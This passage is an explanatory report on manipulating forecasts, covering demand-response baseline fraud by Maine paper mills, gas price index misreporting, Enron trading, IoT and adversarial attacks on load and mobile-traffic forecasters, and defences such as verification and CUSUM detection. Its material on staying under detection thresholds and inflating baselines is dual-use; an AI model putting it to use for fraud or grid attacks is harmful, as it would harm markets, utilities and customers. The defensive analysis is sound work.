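| 11 | 17.05 | 19.00 |
| 21 | 16.36 | 19.00 |
| 125 | 16.00 | 19.00 |

Most of the profit came from the frozen baseline. If every day had counted toward the baseline, the false savings would have added up to 330 MWh, twice the 165 MWh of extra power the mill bought. With the baseline frozen for 125 weekdays, about as long as Lincoln took part, they add up to 4,125 MWh, or 25 times the extra power.

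The operator had a good reason for skipping those days. The staff report attached to FERC's *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2012) explains that use on a day when a customer is cutting back isn't typical. Without the exclusion, a customer who really saved 3 MW every day would pull its own baseline down and, after a month, be paid for almost none of the saving. But the same exclusion prevented new data from correcting a false baseline, so the manipulation had a permanent effect, as a shock to a random walk does.

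Lincoln knew about the freeze. In July and August 2007, it checked with Constellation NewEnergy, the company that had enrolled it, that accepted offers would leave the baseline unchanged.

The operator responded in February 2008 by raising the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per MWh, so that fewer offers would be accepted and baselines would update more often. Lincoln's last accepted offer was for 7 February.

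A more recent New England programme, described in Enel's *ISO-NE 30 Minute Demand Response*, averages use over the ten weekdays before the day the operator calls for a reduction. This is an AR(10) with every weight equal to 0.1. An extra 3 MW on one day raises the baseline by 0.3 MW for ten weekdays and then drops out. Each extra MWh bought can therefore create at most one MWh of false savings, and only if the operator calls for reductions on all ten days, so the Maine mills' method would make little profit.

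### What made it fraud

The meters correctly recorded power that both mills had really bought, so an accuracy check would have found nothing wrong. The mills' actions were nudges, although they changed only where the power came from and not how much the mills consumed.

Lincoln therefore argued that its electricity use without its old generator was a fair guide to future use, because the generator was unreliable. It also said that no rule had prohibited turning the generator down, and that neither the operator nor Constellation had objected. FERC's enforcement staff replied that the generator had failed only five times in the 16 months up to July 2007, not counting mill shutdowns and a planned overhaul.

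FERC relied mainly on the timing. Lincoln had turned the generator down only during the programme's hours, even though its own power was cheaper. FERC found no legitimate purpose for this, and held that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking a specific rule. The case therefore depended on Lincoln's motives and its departure from routine, which a forecaster can't observe directly in the series.

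FERC ordered Lincoln to pay a $5 million penalty and repay what it had received. It also set penalties of $7.5 million for Competitive Energy Services and $1.25 million for Richard Silkman, the firm's managing member, who had proposed the plan to Rumford, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013). These were a regulator's findings, which FERC then had to ask federal district courts to affirm, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Petitions District Court to Affirm Penalties in ISO-NE Demand Response Cases* (2013).

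Rumford settled without admitting or denying a violation. It agreed to a $10 million penalty, but its parent company had taken it into bankruptcy, and FERC accepted $3,036,419 for both the penalty and the repayment, with $200,000 going towards the penalty.

Many customers have baselines they could try to inflate. DNV KEMA's *Development of Demand Response Mechanism* (2013), a review of American practice for Australia's market operator, found that demand response supported 7–8% of New England's system in 2010 and just over 10% of the system run by PJM, which stretches from Illinois to New Jersey.

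### A data centre that changed its use to match a forecast

The 2016 paper footnotes its remark about a mill turning on heaters with a news report about the Microsoft data centre mentioned earlier, in Quincy, Washington. Microsoft, however, was trying to match a forecast it had already filed, not to mislead a forecaster.

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that the local utility had several years of poor forecasts based on figures from its large customers. The utility therefore required these customers to file a forecast each autumn for the following calendar year, and charged a penalty if their use was too far above or below the forecast. Similarly, many utility contracts compensate the supplier when a data centre buys less than it requested, according to the trade publication Data Center Knowledge.

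In mid-December 2011, Microsoft burned an extra 5–7 MW of power and told the utility it would continue unless the utility reduced a $210,000 penalty. Its use rose from 28.5 MW on 16 December to 34 MW three days later. The utility's board voted four to one to waive all but $60,000. Yahoo, which also faced a penalty, simply paid its $94,608. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Denies Energy Waste At Data Centre* reports that Microsoft later said the press had overstated the matter.

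The utility had introduced the penalty to get better forecasts, but near the end of the year it gave customers a reason to waste electricity. Wasting it could also hide a bad forecast. If the utility later used the December figures to predict Microsoft's demand, it would be using values that Microsoft had altered to avoid the penalty, with no interest in the next forecast.

### Why a regional forecast is harder to move

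New England typically uses well over 10,000 MW, so Lincoln's extra 3 MW was less than 0.03% of the total. If regional demand is 15,000 MW, a company that wants to raise it by 1% for a day needs to use an extra 150 MW for 24 hours, or 3,600 MWh. At the $60 per MWh that Lincoln paid, this would cost $216,000, and few companies could use so much extra power at short notice.

The forecast would probably rise by less than 1%, because recent demand is only one of its inputs. ISO New England's forecasting procedure combines weather forecasts with records of past weather and demand. It uses a neural network and comparisons with similar days in the past. If a factory turns on its heaters and makes demand unusually high on a mild Tuesday, Wednesday's weather forecast still points to ordinary demand.

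An attacker with access to the data could add 150 MW to a reported total without using or paying for any power, but she would have to break into the operator's systems or work there. A customer who tampers with its own meter can misreport only its own consumption.

### Experiments with false load and weather data

In *Benchmarking Robustness of Load Forecasting Models under Data Integrity Attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) corrupted the demand history used to fit four forecasting models, multiplying randomly chosen values by random factors. They then used the models to forecast demand a year ahead. Support vector regression, which ignores small errors and limits the influence of large ones, was the most robust. Ordinary multiple linear regression was nearly as robust, and more so than a neural network and a fuzzy regression model. None of the four gave satisfactory forecasts once the corruption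 was large.

Tests using random corruption probably understate the damage a skilled attacker could do to a fitted model, but they do show that a linear model can withstand crude attacks about as well as more elaborate models can.

The weather input may be easier to reach than the demand record, because some forecasters obtain it from outside services over the internet. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Tan and Zhang altered only the temperature forecasts given to a load forecaster. An attacker who didn't know the forecasting model or the layout of the grid could still push the load forecast up or down at will. In simulations, the errors raised operating costs and forced the operator to cut off some customers.

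Temperature is an attractive target because a small false reading can shift a forecast as much as a large change in real demand. Suppose that on hot days a utility's forecast rises by 1.5% for each extra degree. Reporting a temperature two degrees too high would then raise the forecast by 3%. To get the same increase from a model that carries 0.9 of any change in yesterday's demand into today's forecast, an attacker would need to raise real demand by about 3.3%, or 500 MW in a region that uses 15,000 MW. However, a utility can compare one weather service with another, whereas it usually has only one record of its own demand.

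The attacks by Su, Tokgoz and their colleagues, described earlier, also used electricity data. But Tokgoz and colleagues' data covered so few houses that one false series could make up much of the total. None of these experiments interfered with a working utility.

### Could hijacked appliances supply the demand?

An attacker who controls other people's appliances can change real consumption without paying for the power. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) studied this possibility for internet-connected air conditioners and heaters, assuming that an air conditioner uses about 1 kW and a water heater 5 kW. At those ratings, the 150 MW in the New England example would take 150,000 air conditioners or 30,000 water heaters, all of them off when the attack begins.

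In a simulation of the Polish grid at a summer peak, a sudden 1% rise in demand overloaded one line after another until most customers had lost power. To cause that rise, an attacker would need to control about 210,000 air conditioners, a number equal to 1.5% of Polish households.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) questioned this result in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They simulated similar attacks on a large North American grid and included the equipment that real grids use to disconnect some customers automatically and save the rest of the system. The attacks could split the grid or cut off part of the demand, but the protections prevented a general blackout in a wide range of cases. In response, *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) argues that an attacker who knows the state of the grid can do more damage by choosing when and where to switch the appliances on.

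This dispute is about sudden jumps, which are dangerous because the forecast doesn't include them. *MaMIoT* (2021) examines a less noticeable attack on prices. Electricity markets settle much of the next day's supply in advance, based on expected demand. After the forecast is issued, the attacker makes actual demand slightly higher or lower than expected, which makes the forecast wrong without altering its inputs. This moves the price at which participants buy or sell the difference. Using data from two large markets, *MaMIoT* found that the attack could substantially raise the profits of chosen participants or impose losses on others.

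Steering the forecast itself with appliances would be harder. The extra demand would have to last long enough to enter the record that the model uses, giving owners hours or days to notice a cold house or a large bill. Some of the extra demand would also be offset later. For example, a water heater that has run early needs less power afterwards because the tank is already hot. Demand would then drop after the attacker raised it, whereas in an autoregressive environment the rise would last.

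## Can financial and demand forecasts be manipulated in practice?

The 2016 attack on natural gas forecasts was a simulation, but gas traders at several American companies did falsify prices between about 1998 and 2002. They reported invented trades to the publications that compiled the market's price indices. Investigators later obtained phone recordings and trading records that provide good evidence of what the traders did, but there is much less evidence of how the false reports affected forecasts.

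### False reports to a gas price index

Traders agreed many gas prices privately, so trade publications worked out the going rate by asking them. *Gas Daily* published a daily index for more than 100 places, and *Inside FERC* published a monthly one. Contracts worth billions of dollars depended on these numbers. Five companies (Dynegy, AEP, Williams, CMS and El Paso) admitted that employees had sent in false figures, according to the FERC staff's *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003).

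Some traders invented trades, while others reported real ones but left out those that hurt their position or inflated the volume of those that helped it. At El Paso this was called reporting the "book bias", which meant reporting high prices when the company would gain from a rise and low prices when it would gain from a fall.

A trader can move a price index by reporting true prices but exaggerating the volume traded. Suppose three companies each report 10 units of gas, at $3.95, $4.00 and $4.05, so the index, a volume-weighted average, is $4.00. If the third company claims to have traded 30 units, the index rises to $4.02. If thirty companies reported with the same $4.00 average, that exaggeration would raise the index by only about a third of a cent, so the method works best in markets with few traders.

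El Paso's false reports were cautious. Its records show that, outside the western states, only 16 of the 2,262 trades it reported between July 2000 and December 2001 matched a real trade in both price and volume. Yet about nine in ten of the reported prices were inside the market's trading range or within 1% of it. *Gas Daily* looked for prices more than two standard deviations from the average, and some traders knew how the publications filtered reports. In the terms of the 2016 paper, these traders faced almost no penalty for a false price until it reached a fairly hard limit.

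A recorded call between *Gas Daily* and a Williams trader in the Northeast is the clearest sign that an index moved. So few people had reported trades at one location that Williams's figures changed the index by up to 10 cents per million British thermal units (MMBtu), the standard unit for gas. On a contract for a million MMBtu, that is a difference of up to $100,000. FERC's staff found that the Williams trading desk had profited from the price movements.

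Companies later paid penalties for these false reports. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices futures markets, settled with Dynegy and its partner West Coast Power for $5 million. It found that Dynegy had West Coast pose as the other party to fictitious trades so that the publications would accept them. The charge was attempted manipulation, and the scheme could have affected futures prices if it had succeeded, according to the CFTC's *Dynegy Marketing & Trade and West Coast Power LLC Pay $5 Million* (2002). El Paso's trading unit paid $20 million to settle similar charges, according to the CFTC's *El Paso Trading Unit Agrees to Pay $20 Million* (2003), and Aquila's trading arm paid $26.5 million, according to the CFTC (2004).

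Some traders claimed that they had lied only to cancel out other companies' lies. FERC's staff rejected this, partly because several large companies bought gas at fixed prices and sold it at the index price, so all of them gained from a higher index. In December 2000, large buyers' fixed-price purchases in southern California were on average $0.78 per MMBtu below the index. Sales in the same data weaken the evidence that the index was inflated, because fixed-price sales were $0.30 above it. If an inflated index had been the only problem, both purchases and sales should have been below it.

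According to the staff's interviews, traders checked *Gas Daily* every day and used the previous day's index as a guide to the opening price. This is an informal AR(1) forecast with a weight of 1, so a false report that raised the index by 10 cents would also raise the expected opening price by 10 cents. If traders then did business at the higher price, the false report would have changed real market prices. The staff believed that false reports fed back into prices in this way, but they did not measure how opening prices responded to particular false reports.

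### Trades made to move a price

A trader can also change the price itself by buying or selling quickly. The energy company Enron did this on the morning of 19 July 2001, on an online platform where it was the buyer or seller in every trade. A later chapter of FERC's *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) reconstructs the trading from the platform's records.

Just after 9:20, an Enron manager took over the desk that set the price of gas for next-day delivery at Henry Hub in Louisiana, the main US pricing point. He raised the price from $3.03 to $3.10 in 13 minutes and kept buying until Enron had added about 712,000 MMBtu to its position. Meanwhile, eight Enron traders, apparently including the manager, were building up contracts that would pay out if gas prices fell. He began to sell at 9:41, and by 9:54 the price of next-day gas had fallen to $2.915.

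The buying and selling lost about $86,000. The eight traders' contracts made $3,181,756 that day, about 37 times that loss. The staff acknowledged that deciding which profits came from the manipulation is somewhat arbitrary, since prices might have fallen anyway. A smaller trial run five weeks earlier had made only $18,525 after losses.

Most of those contracts followed the price of gas for August, so they give some idea of how the push affected expectations. While next-day gas rose by 7 cents, the August price rose by about 2 cents. It then fell by 9 cents from its peak while next-day gas fell by 18.5 cents. Traders seem to have treated much of the movement as temporary. But these changes happened over a few minutes, and other news could have affected the August price.

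In a thin market, a single buyer can have a much larger effect. At Topock, on the California border, the energy company Reliant bought and sold many times the gas it needed in rapid bursts. It sold near the top of the price rises it caused, which lowered the cost of the gas it kept. Between December 2000 and February 2001, it took part in nearly half of the next-day trades at Topock on Enron's platform. FERC's staff estimated that this trading raised the December price by $8.54 per MMBtu, though that figure depends on a statistical model of what the price would otherwise have been. The staff found that Reliant had broken no explicit rule.

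### Why a random walk leaves little more to gain

Enron and Reliant gained from the price move itself, so they did not need to deceive a forecasting model. For most traded prices, deceiving one would have added little to that gain.

Daily prices in active markets behave roughly like a random walk, so Bob's best forecast, however far ahead, is the latest price:

$$\hat{x}_{t+h} = x_t$$

If Alice pushes the price up by s, all of Bob's forecasts rise by s. But Bob trades on the *change* he expects, $\hat{x}_{t+h} - x_t$, which is zero both before and after her push, so he has no new reason to buy or sell. If the price really is a random walk, her push also lasts, so his higher forecasts are correct on average.

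If the price departs slightly from a random walk, Alice can influence the price change Bob expects, but only a little. If the price drifts back towards a long-run level with a daily weight of 0.99, and Alice pushes it 2% above that level, Bob expects it to fall by 0.02% the next day. If daily price changes instead follow an AR(1) with a weight of 0.05, he expects a 2% rise to be followed by another 0.1%. To make him expect a further rise of 1%, Alice would have to push the price up by 20%, and anyone who could do that would have easier ways to profit.

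Liu and colleagues' attack increased the error of exchange-rate forecasts, but even a forecaster who simply repeated the latest rate would be 2% out if that rate was wrong by 2%. He could discover the mistake by checking another quote. The experiment involved no trading, so the increase in error doesn't show that an attacker would profit.

An attacker gains more from manipulating a forecast when someone plans around the future *level* of a price. For example, a utility deciding whether to sign a two-year power contract may pay more if it expects today's high prices to last.

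### Did distorted prices change expectations?

Several western utilities signed long-term contracts during the California energy crisis of 2000–2001 and later tried to have them changed. They argued that dysfunction in the spot market, where energy is sold for immediate delivery, had inflated the long-term prices. An expert for one utility found a strong relationship between spot and long-term prices, but two experts for the sellers found no statistically significant one.

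FERC's staff then ran their own regressions on 1,066 contracts signed between January 2000 and June 2001. They controlled for the season and for the price of gas for future delivery, which is the main cost of generating power in the region. A spot price 10% higher went with the following increases in contract prices:

| Average time to delivery | Increase in contract price |
|---|---|
| 1–2 years | 3.3% |
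| 3–4 years | 1.2% |
| 5–8 years | 0.5% |

Electricity is hard to store, so a buyer can't meet next year's needs with power bought today. The staff therefore took the link as a sign that people had used current prices to predict future ones. The effect fades further into the future, as it would in forecasts from a stationary autoregressive model.

At Palo Verde in Arizona, contracts with 1–2 years to delivery cost an average of $123.28 per megawatt-hour in early 2001. If the spot price had been double its proper level, the staff's estimates imply that the same contracts would have cost $94.73 without the distortion, so sellers would have gained $28.55 per megawatt-hour.

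This is the closest these cases come to showing a manipulated forecast, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, the regressions cover all high spot prices, whatever caused them, and the staff named supply shortages and a badly designed market as the root causes of the crisis. GAO's *Natural Gas* (2002) similarly found that market forces had contributed to the jump in gas prices, but did not rule out manipulation. Second, the fading pattern disappeared after regulators limited spot prices in June 2001. The increase was then 1.2% for the nearest contracts and 1.5% for the most distant, which is hard to explain if people were using a simple autoregressive rule.

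### Profits moved between quarters

An owner selling her company controls the whole series that the buyer will use, whereas the attacker in Chen and Zhu's test had to shift the growth of the entire US economy. She can use channel stuffing, which Alfeld and colleagues mention, by shipping distributors more goods than they currently need so that later sales count now. She can also move large purchases into quarters that are already poor, so that the following quarters look like a recovery.

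Moving profits changes Bob's forecasts even if his weights stay fixed. Suppose he predicts each quarter's profit with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 on the previous two quarters. Just before the sale, Alice brings forward $1 million of profit from the coming quarter. His forecasts for the next four quarters rise by $0.60, $0.66, $0.58 and $0.54 million, or about $2.4 million in total. If he pays eight times his forecast of annual profit, he overpays by about $19 million. Actual profit in the first of those quarters is also $1 million lower, because Alice has already counted that $1 million, so his forecast for the year is about $3.4 million too high.

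The seller could instead move $1 million from the second-to-last quarter into the last one. The buyer's forecast for the year then rises by only $1.5 million, but no shortfall appears after the sale to reveal the shift. Either method may cost her no more than a few discounts to persuade customers or suppliers to change their dates. A buyer who expects such shifts would allow for them. These sums are invented and the sale that Alfeld and colleagues describe is hypothetical, so neither shows that a real buyer's forecast changed.

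### Orders and bookings that nobody intends to keep

Demand forecasts often rely on orders or bookings, which people can inflate cheaply if they can cancel them later. They may do this for reasons unrelated to the forecast.

Suppose five shops each need 20 units of a product, but the supplier has only 80 and divides them in proportion to orders. If every shop orders honestly, each gets 16. If one shop orders 27 instead, it gets about 20 and the others get about 15. If all five then order 30, each gets 16 again, but total orders have risen from 100 to 150. A supplier whose forecast puts a weight of 0.8 on the latest orders now expects 40 more units of demand and may produce goods that nobody wants.

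A rival could use bots to inflate the demand forecast of a hotel that predicts demand from its bookings. If the bots reserve 10 of the hotel's 100 rooms and can cancel free of charge, the hotel may raise its prices and lose real guests to the rival. Fake visits to a website can likewise inflate its traffic forecast and make its owner pay for unneeded capacity, but the attacker has to build or rent a botnet and may gain nothing unless she wants to harm the owner. Both examples are hypothetical.

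### An attack on mobile-network capacity

In *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity*, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil (2026) used recorded mobile traffic to test an attack on a demand forecaster. The forecaster is a neural network that uses the last six traffic readings to predict the capacity needed in the next period. A mobile operator has to decide how much capacity to give each cell, the area one antenna serves. Too much is wasteful, while too little can breach service agreements and lead to penalties.

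Their attacker faces realistic limits on timing. She can't alter readings that the network has already used, and she has to act before she knows the next period's traffic. In each period she does the following:

1. She estimates the traffic in the next period.
2. She asks the forecaster what it would predict if current traffic stayed as it is, rose by a fixed amount or fell by that amount.
3. She compares each prediction with her estimate and chooses the option that would cost the operator most.

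The attack is greedy, since it considers only the next forecast. She needs the estimate because the same change can hurt or help the operator. If z is the forecast minus the actual traffic, on a scale where the highest traffic in the training data is 1, the operator's penalty in the experiment is

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.1z & \text{if } z \le 0 \\ 1 - 10z & \text{if } 0 < z \le 0.1 \\ z - 0.1 & \text{if } z > 0.1 \end{cases}$$

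The best forecast is therefore 0.1 above the actual traffic, which leaves a small safety margin. Suppose the actual traffic is 0.40 and the attacker can move the forecast by 0.09:

| Original forecast | Original penalty | Penalty if she lowers it | Penalty if she raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Both forecasts start with the same penalty, but the one just above demand is far more vulnerable. If she raised it by mistake, she would help the operator.

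Miermont and colleagues used traffic from 25 cells in central Milan, recorded every ten minutes in 2013, and from 30 cells in a 2024 dataset from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), recorded hourly. The attacker could raise or lower each reading by 10% of peak traffic. With fairly good estimates of the next period's traffic, she achieved the following:

| | Milan | ITU |
|---|---|---|
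| Average penalty, before and after | 0.13 → 0.31 | 0.13 → 0.23 |
| Forecasts below actual demand, before and after | 2.9% → 10.5% | 2.3% → 4.4% |
| Average change in the forecasts | 21% | 17% |

The forecasts clearly moved, and by similar amounts in the two datasets. The damage was greater in Milan because more of the original forecasts there were only just above demand. The attack consistently did more harm than changes in random directions. It raised the Milan penalty to 2.4 times its original level, and would have raised it to 3.1 times if the attacker had known the next period's traffic exactly.

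In the test, the researchers made the attacker's estimates by adding random noise to the true future traffic, instead of using a real forecasting model. The estimates were therefore right on average, which a real attacker could not count on. The simulated attacker could also query the operator's own forecaster at will. Miermont and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a substitute on traffic inferred from unencrypted control signals, but they did not test this.

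Controlling enough devices may be a bigger obstacle. To lower traffic by 10% of the peak, the attacker needs devices that normally carry that much traffic and that she can switch off. To raise traffic by the same amount in another period, she needs those devices to be able to carry 20% of the peak. In Milan, she would have to do this in every cell she attacks, within each ten-minute period. She could gain if the operator owed her compensation for poor service, or if she was a competitor, but the experiment did not compare her costs with any gain.

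Miermont and colleagues also retrained the Milan forecasters on only manipulated data and tested them on unaltered traffic. When the changes were 20% of the peak, random changes raised the average penalty by 0.25, compared with only 0.02 for changes from the attack with fairly good estimates. The researchers suggest that well-aimed changes form a regular pattern, which a network can learn without losing much accuracy on normal traffic. An attacker who wants to spoil the operator's next model might therefore do better with random changes, even though they do less harm to the current one.

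## How can a forecaster detect or limit manipulation?

A forecaster who depends on other people's figures can check some of them. For example, a utility can read a meter itself, and the buyer of a business can ask for the invoices behind one quarter's profit. Checking costs money, so the forecaster should check the figures that would cause the most harm if they were false. In 2017, Alfeld and colleagues worked out how to choose which figures to check.

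### Which day should Bob check?

In this set-up, Bob, the forecaster, first commits to verifying one day's value and announces the day. Alice, the manipulator, studies his model, his choice and the true values, then alters the other days' values within her limits. Bob's loss is the squared distance between his forecast and the one he would have made from the true values. He knows Alice's limits but not her target or her effort cost.

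Because the forecaster doesn't know the attacker's target, he prepares for the worst case, an attacker who pushes the forecast as far as possible from its unmanipulated value. No attacker can cause a larger loss, and some attacker may want exactly the forecast that results. Alfeld and colleagues prove that guarding against every possible attacker is therefore the same problem as guarding against this one.

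For a linear forecaster, an alteration δ shifts the forecasts by Mδ, whatever the true values are. If the squares of Alice's changes can add up to at most 1, the worst loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}\|M\delta\|^2 = \sigma_{\max}(M)^2$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(M)$ is the largest singular value of M, the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Checking a day forces its change to zero, which deletes one column of M. Bob calculates the largest singular value of what remains for each day he could check, and picks the day that leaves the smallest. If some forecasts matter more to him, or Alice can change some values more easily, he rescales the rows and columns of M first.

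In the paper's example, Bob predicts Friday's stock price as 1.5 times Thursday's minus 1.0 times Wednesday's, then applies the same rule again for Saturday. With columns for Wednesday and Thursday,

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1.5 \\ -1.5 & 1.25 \end{bmatrix}$$

| Bob checks | Alice's worst attack | Shift in Friday's forecast | Shift in Saturday's forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wednesday −0.68, Thursday +0.74 | 1.78 | 1.94 | 6.92 |
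| Wednesday | Thursday +1 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 3.81 |
| Thursday | Wednesday −1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.25 |

Bob should check Thursday. Checking either day removes about half of the loss, because Alice's best attack changes both days in ways that reinforce each other.

Alfeld and colleagues consider only announced checks, but a secret one would protect Bob better here. Suppose he checks Thursday with probability 0.54 and Wednesday otherwise. Alice knows these odds but must file both figures before she learns which day he checks. Within her budget, she can then cause expected damage of at most 1.75, little more than half of 3.25.

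The best day to check also depends on how far ahead Bob forecasts. With his usual weights of 0.5 and −0.6, he should check Monday if he forecasts one or two days ahead, but Tuesday if he forecasts three. For any AR(2) and a two-day forecast, comparing the two columns of M shows that he should check the later day when

$$\theta_1^2 > (\theta_2 - 1)^2 - 2$$

The boundary is a hyperbola, so a simple rule about which weight is larger can't reproduce it. Alfeld and colleagues mapped the best choice for AR(2) models over several horizons and found similarly curved boundaries, which they compare to bat wings.

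### How much a single check achieved

They then fitted AR(5) models to daily prices in ten futures markets, including gold, natural gas, the Russian rouble and the Nasdaq 100 index, using about a month of data for each. Bob forecast seven days ahead. Checking the best day cut the worst-case loss by between 78% (the rouble) and more than 97% (silver). The best day was always the last one, which also had the largest weight in every fitted model.

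These percentages don't depend on Alice's budget, because every loss is proportional to the square of her budget. Since the loss is squared, a 78% cut means that Alice can shift the forecasts about 53% less, and a 97% cut about 83% less.

The cuts are so large because nearly all of Alice's influence on forecasts of daily prices comes from the latest value. But exchanges publish their futures prices, so Alice would struggle to falsify yesterday's price when Bob can look it up elsewhere. The result probably matters more for series that only one party can see, but forecasts of those series may depend less on the latest value.

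Alfeld and colleagues generated 10,000 random stationary AR(5) models to test whether "check the last day" is a good general rule. Checking the last day was best in about 49% of them, and checking the day with the largest weight was best in about 55%. In 24% of the models, neither was the best day to check.

The two rules gave the same day in about 31% of the models, and that day was the best one in 29% of all the models, so Bob can be fairly confident when the rules agree. When they disagree, each is right well under half the time. The exact calculation requires solving only five small matrix problems, so he has little reason to rely on either rule.

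The method also works for other measures of loss if Alice's limit has the matching form. If each of her changes is capped and Bob cares about his largest single error, the worst case is the largest sum of absolute values along a row of M. If the total size of her changes is capped and Bob adds up his absolute errors, the worst case is the largest such sum down a column. (The paper swaps rows and columns here.) The choice of measure can change Bob's decision. In the stock example, checking Wednesday and checking Thursday protect him equally well when each change is capped and he cares about his largest single error.

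In mixed cases, such as a squared loss with a cap on each change, finding the worst attack is computationally hard in general. It is still practical for a short model, because the worst attack always changes every value by the maximum allowed, either up or down. With five past values, Bob can try all 32 combinations.

Alfeld and colleagues also suggest that a forecaster could choose among several models by comparing their worst-case losses. Used alone, this criterion would favour a model with every weight at zero, which cannot be manipulated but has no predictive value. The forecaster would have to weigh worst-case loss against ordinary accuracy, which the paper's framework leaves out.

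Inspection works only against false reports, so it would not have caught the Maine paper mills. To find nudges, Bob has to check how accurate his forecasts have been.

### What a manipulation leaves in the forecast errors

Each day Bob can compare the new value with his forecast from the day before. If his equation matches the environment's, the difference is

$$e_t = u_{t-1} + w_{t-1}$$

the nudge plus the noise that arrived with it. Everything the environment carried over from earlier nudges is already in his forecast. So what matters for detection is the size of each new nudge relative to the noise, not how far the series has moved.

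A false report affects Bob's forecast errors for longer than a real change to the series does. If Alice reports one value too high by δ, Bob's error that day is too high by δ. His AR(2) then uses the false value in its next two forecasts, which makes the next day's error too low by 0.5δ and the following day's too high by 0.6δ. If δ is large compared with the noise, Bob can tell from this pattern that somebody misreported a value instead of changing the series.

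The errors become harder to interpret when Bob's equation is slightly wrong. In the two-nudge example, he uses a weight of 0.6 while the environment's is 0.5. An attacker who follows the LQR policy for a long time holds his forecasts at 0.935 on average while the series averages 1.56, so his predictions are about 0.62 too low on average. Her reactions to the series also change the correlation between one day's error and the next. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, that correlation is about −0.09 without an attack and −0.38 with one.

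Bob can find both signs only in the errors of his old model. As the refitting example showed, a model refitted to the attacked series has errors that show neither sign, so he should test the old model before he replaces it. He should also investigate if the fitted weight suddenly falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

### A small sequential test

The simplest alarm goes off when a single forecast error exceeds a threshold, such as three standard deviations of the noise. This would immediately catch the nudges in Chen and Zhu's GNP test, which were several times larger than the noise. With that threshold, the alarm takes 44 days on average to detect a steady nudge of one standard deviation.

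Bob can do better by accumulating small pieces of evidence. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives its general form, in which each observation adds the logarithm of how much more likely it is under an attack than without one, and the score never falls below zero. For an upward nudge of one standard deviation, with errors measured in the same units, this becomes

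$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - 0.5)$$

Bob subtracts 0.5 because that is halfway between the average error without an attack (0) and with one (1). Without an attack the score tends to fall back to zero, and with one it climbs by about half a unit a day. In this invented run, Alice starts adding 1 on day 1, and the alarm goes off when the score passes 5:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
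|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.6 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Score | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

No single error would have looked suspicious, but the test detects the attack on day 9. Detection takes about 10 days on average, and when there is no attack, the test gives a false alarm about once every 930 days. Bob also runs a second score, with the signs reversed, to detect downward nudges.

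A false alarm every 930 days may sound harmless, but a company that monitors 500 series this way would get one about every two days. It can raise the threshold, at the price of slower detection. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed fixing the average time between false alarms and then minimising the worst-case average delay, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. By that standard no test beats CUSUM, provided that Bob knows what kind of change to look for. If N is the average number of days between false alarms, Lorden's formula for the delay when N is large is

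$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log N}{D}, \qquad D = \frac{u^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence each observation provides on average. Halving the nudge cuts it to a quarter.

### How an attacker stays under the threshold

Lorden's formula assumes that the size of the attacker's nudge doesn't depend on how cautious Bob makes his test. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies an attacker who knows N and chooses the size of her nudge accordingly. For a nudge of 0.1 standard deviations and N = 1,000, Lorden's formula gives a delay of 1,382 days. The true average delay must be shorter, because the alarm would go off by chance sooner than that on average.

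Ramtin and colleagues prove that some classical approximations become exact as the change shrinks. With a threshold h, the average time between false alarms and the delay are then

$$N = \frac{e^h - h - 1}{D}, \qquad \text{delay} = \frac{h - 1 + e^{-h}}{D}$$

The table uses these formulas for steady nudges, with N = 1,000 and a test tuned to each nudge size. The formulas are less accurate for larger nudges.

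| Nudge, in standard deviations of noise | Days until detection | Nudge × days | Nudge squared × days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 83 | 21 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 243 | 24 | 2 |

Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert if her detection delay grows in proportion to N, the average time between false alarms. An attacker who makes steady nudges can stay covert by making their size proportional to 1/√N. For example, if the defender makes false alarms four times rarer, the attacker halves her nudges and goes undetected for four times as long.

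Whether an attacker does better with small nudges over a long time or a short, large push depends on how her gain grows with the size of the nudge. A trader who deals in the same volume every day might gain in proportion to the shift in the forecast, as in the third column, and would do best with small, prolonged nudges. A grid operator's costs may grow more like the square of the forecast error, so someone who wants to harm the operator would do better with a short, large push. Ramtin and colleagues measure total damage as the delay multiplied by a function of the divergence, and they leave the form of that function open.

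Persistent series are the worst case for Bob. In an AR(1) with weight 0.9, steady nudges of 0.25 standard deviations of the noise eventually move the series by 2.5, slightly more than its natural standard deviation of 2.3 in the same units. About 90% of that shift happens within 22 days, while the test takes about 83 days to detect the attack.

### Can an attack be undetectable?

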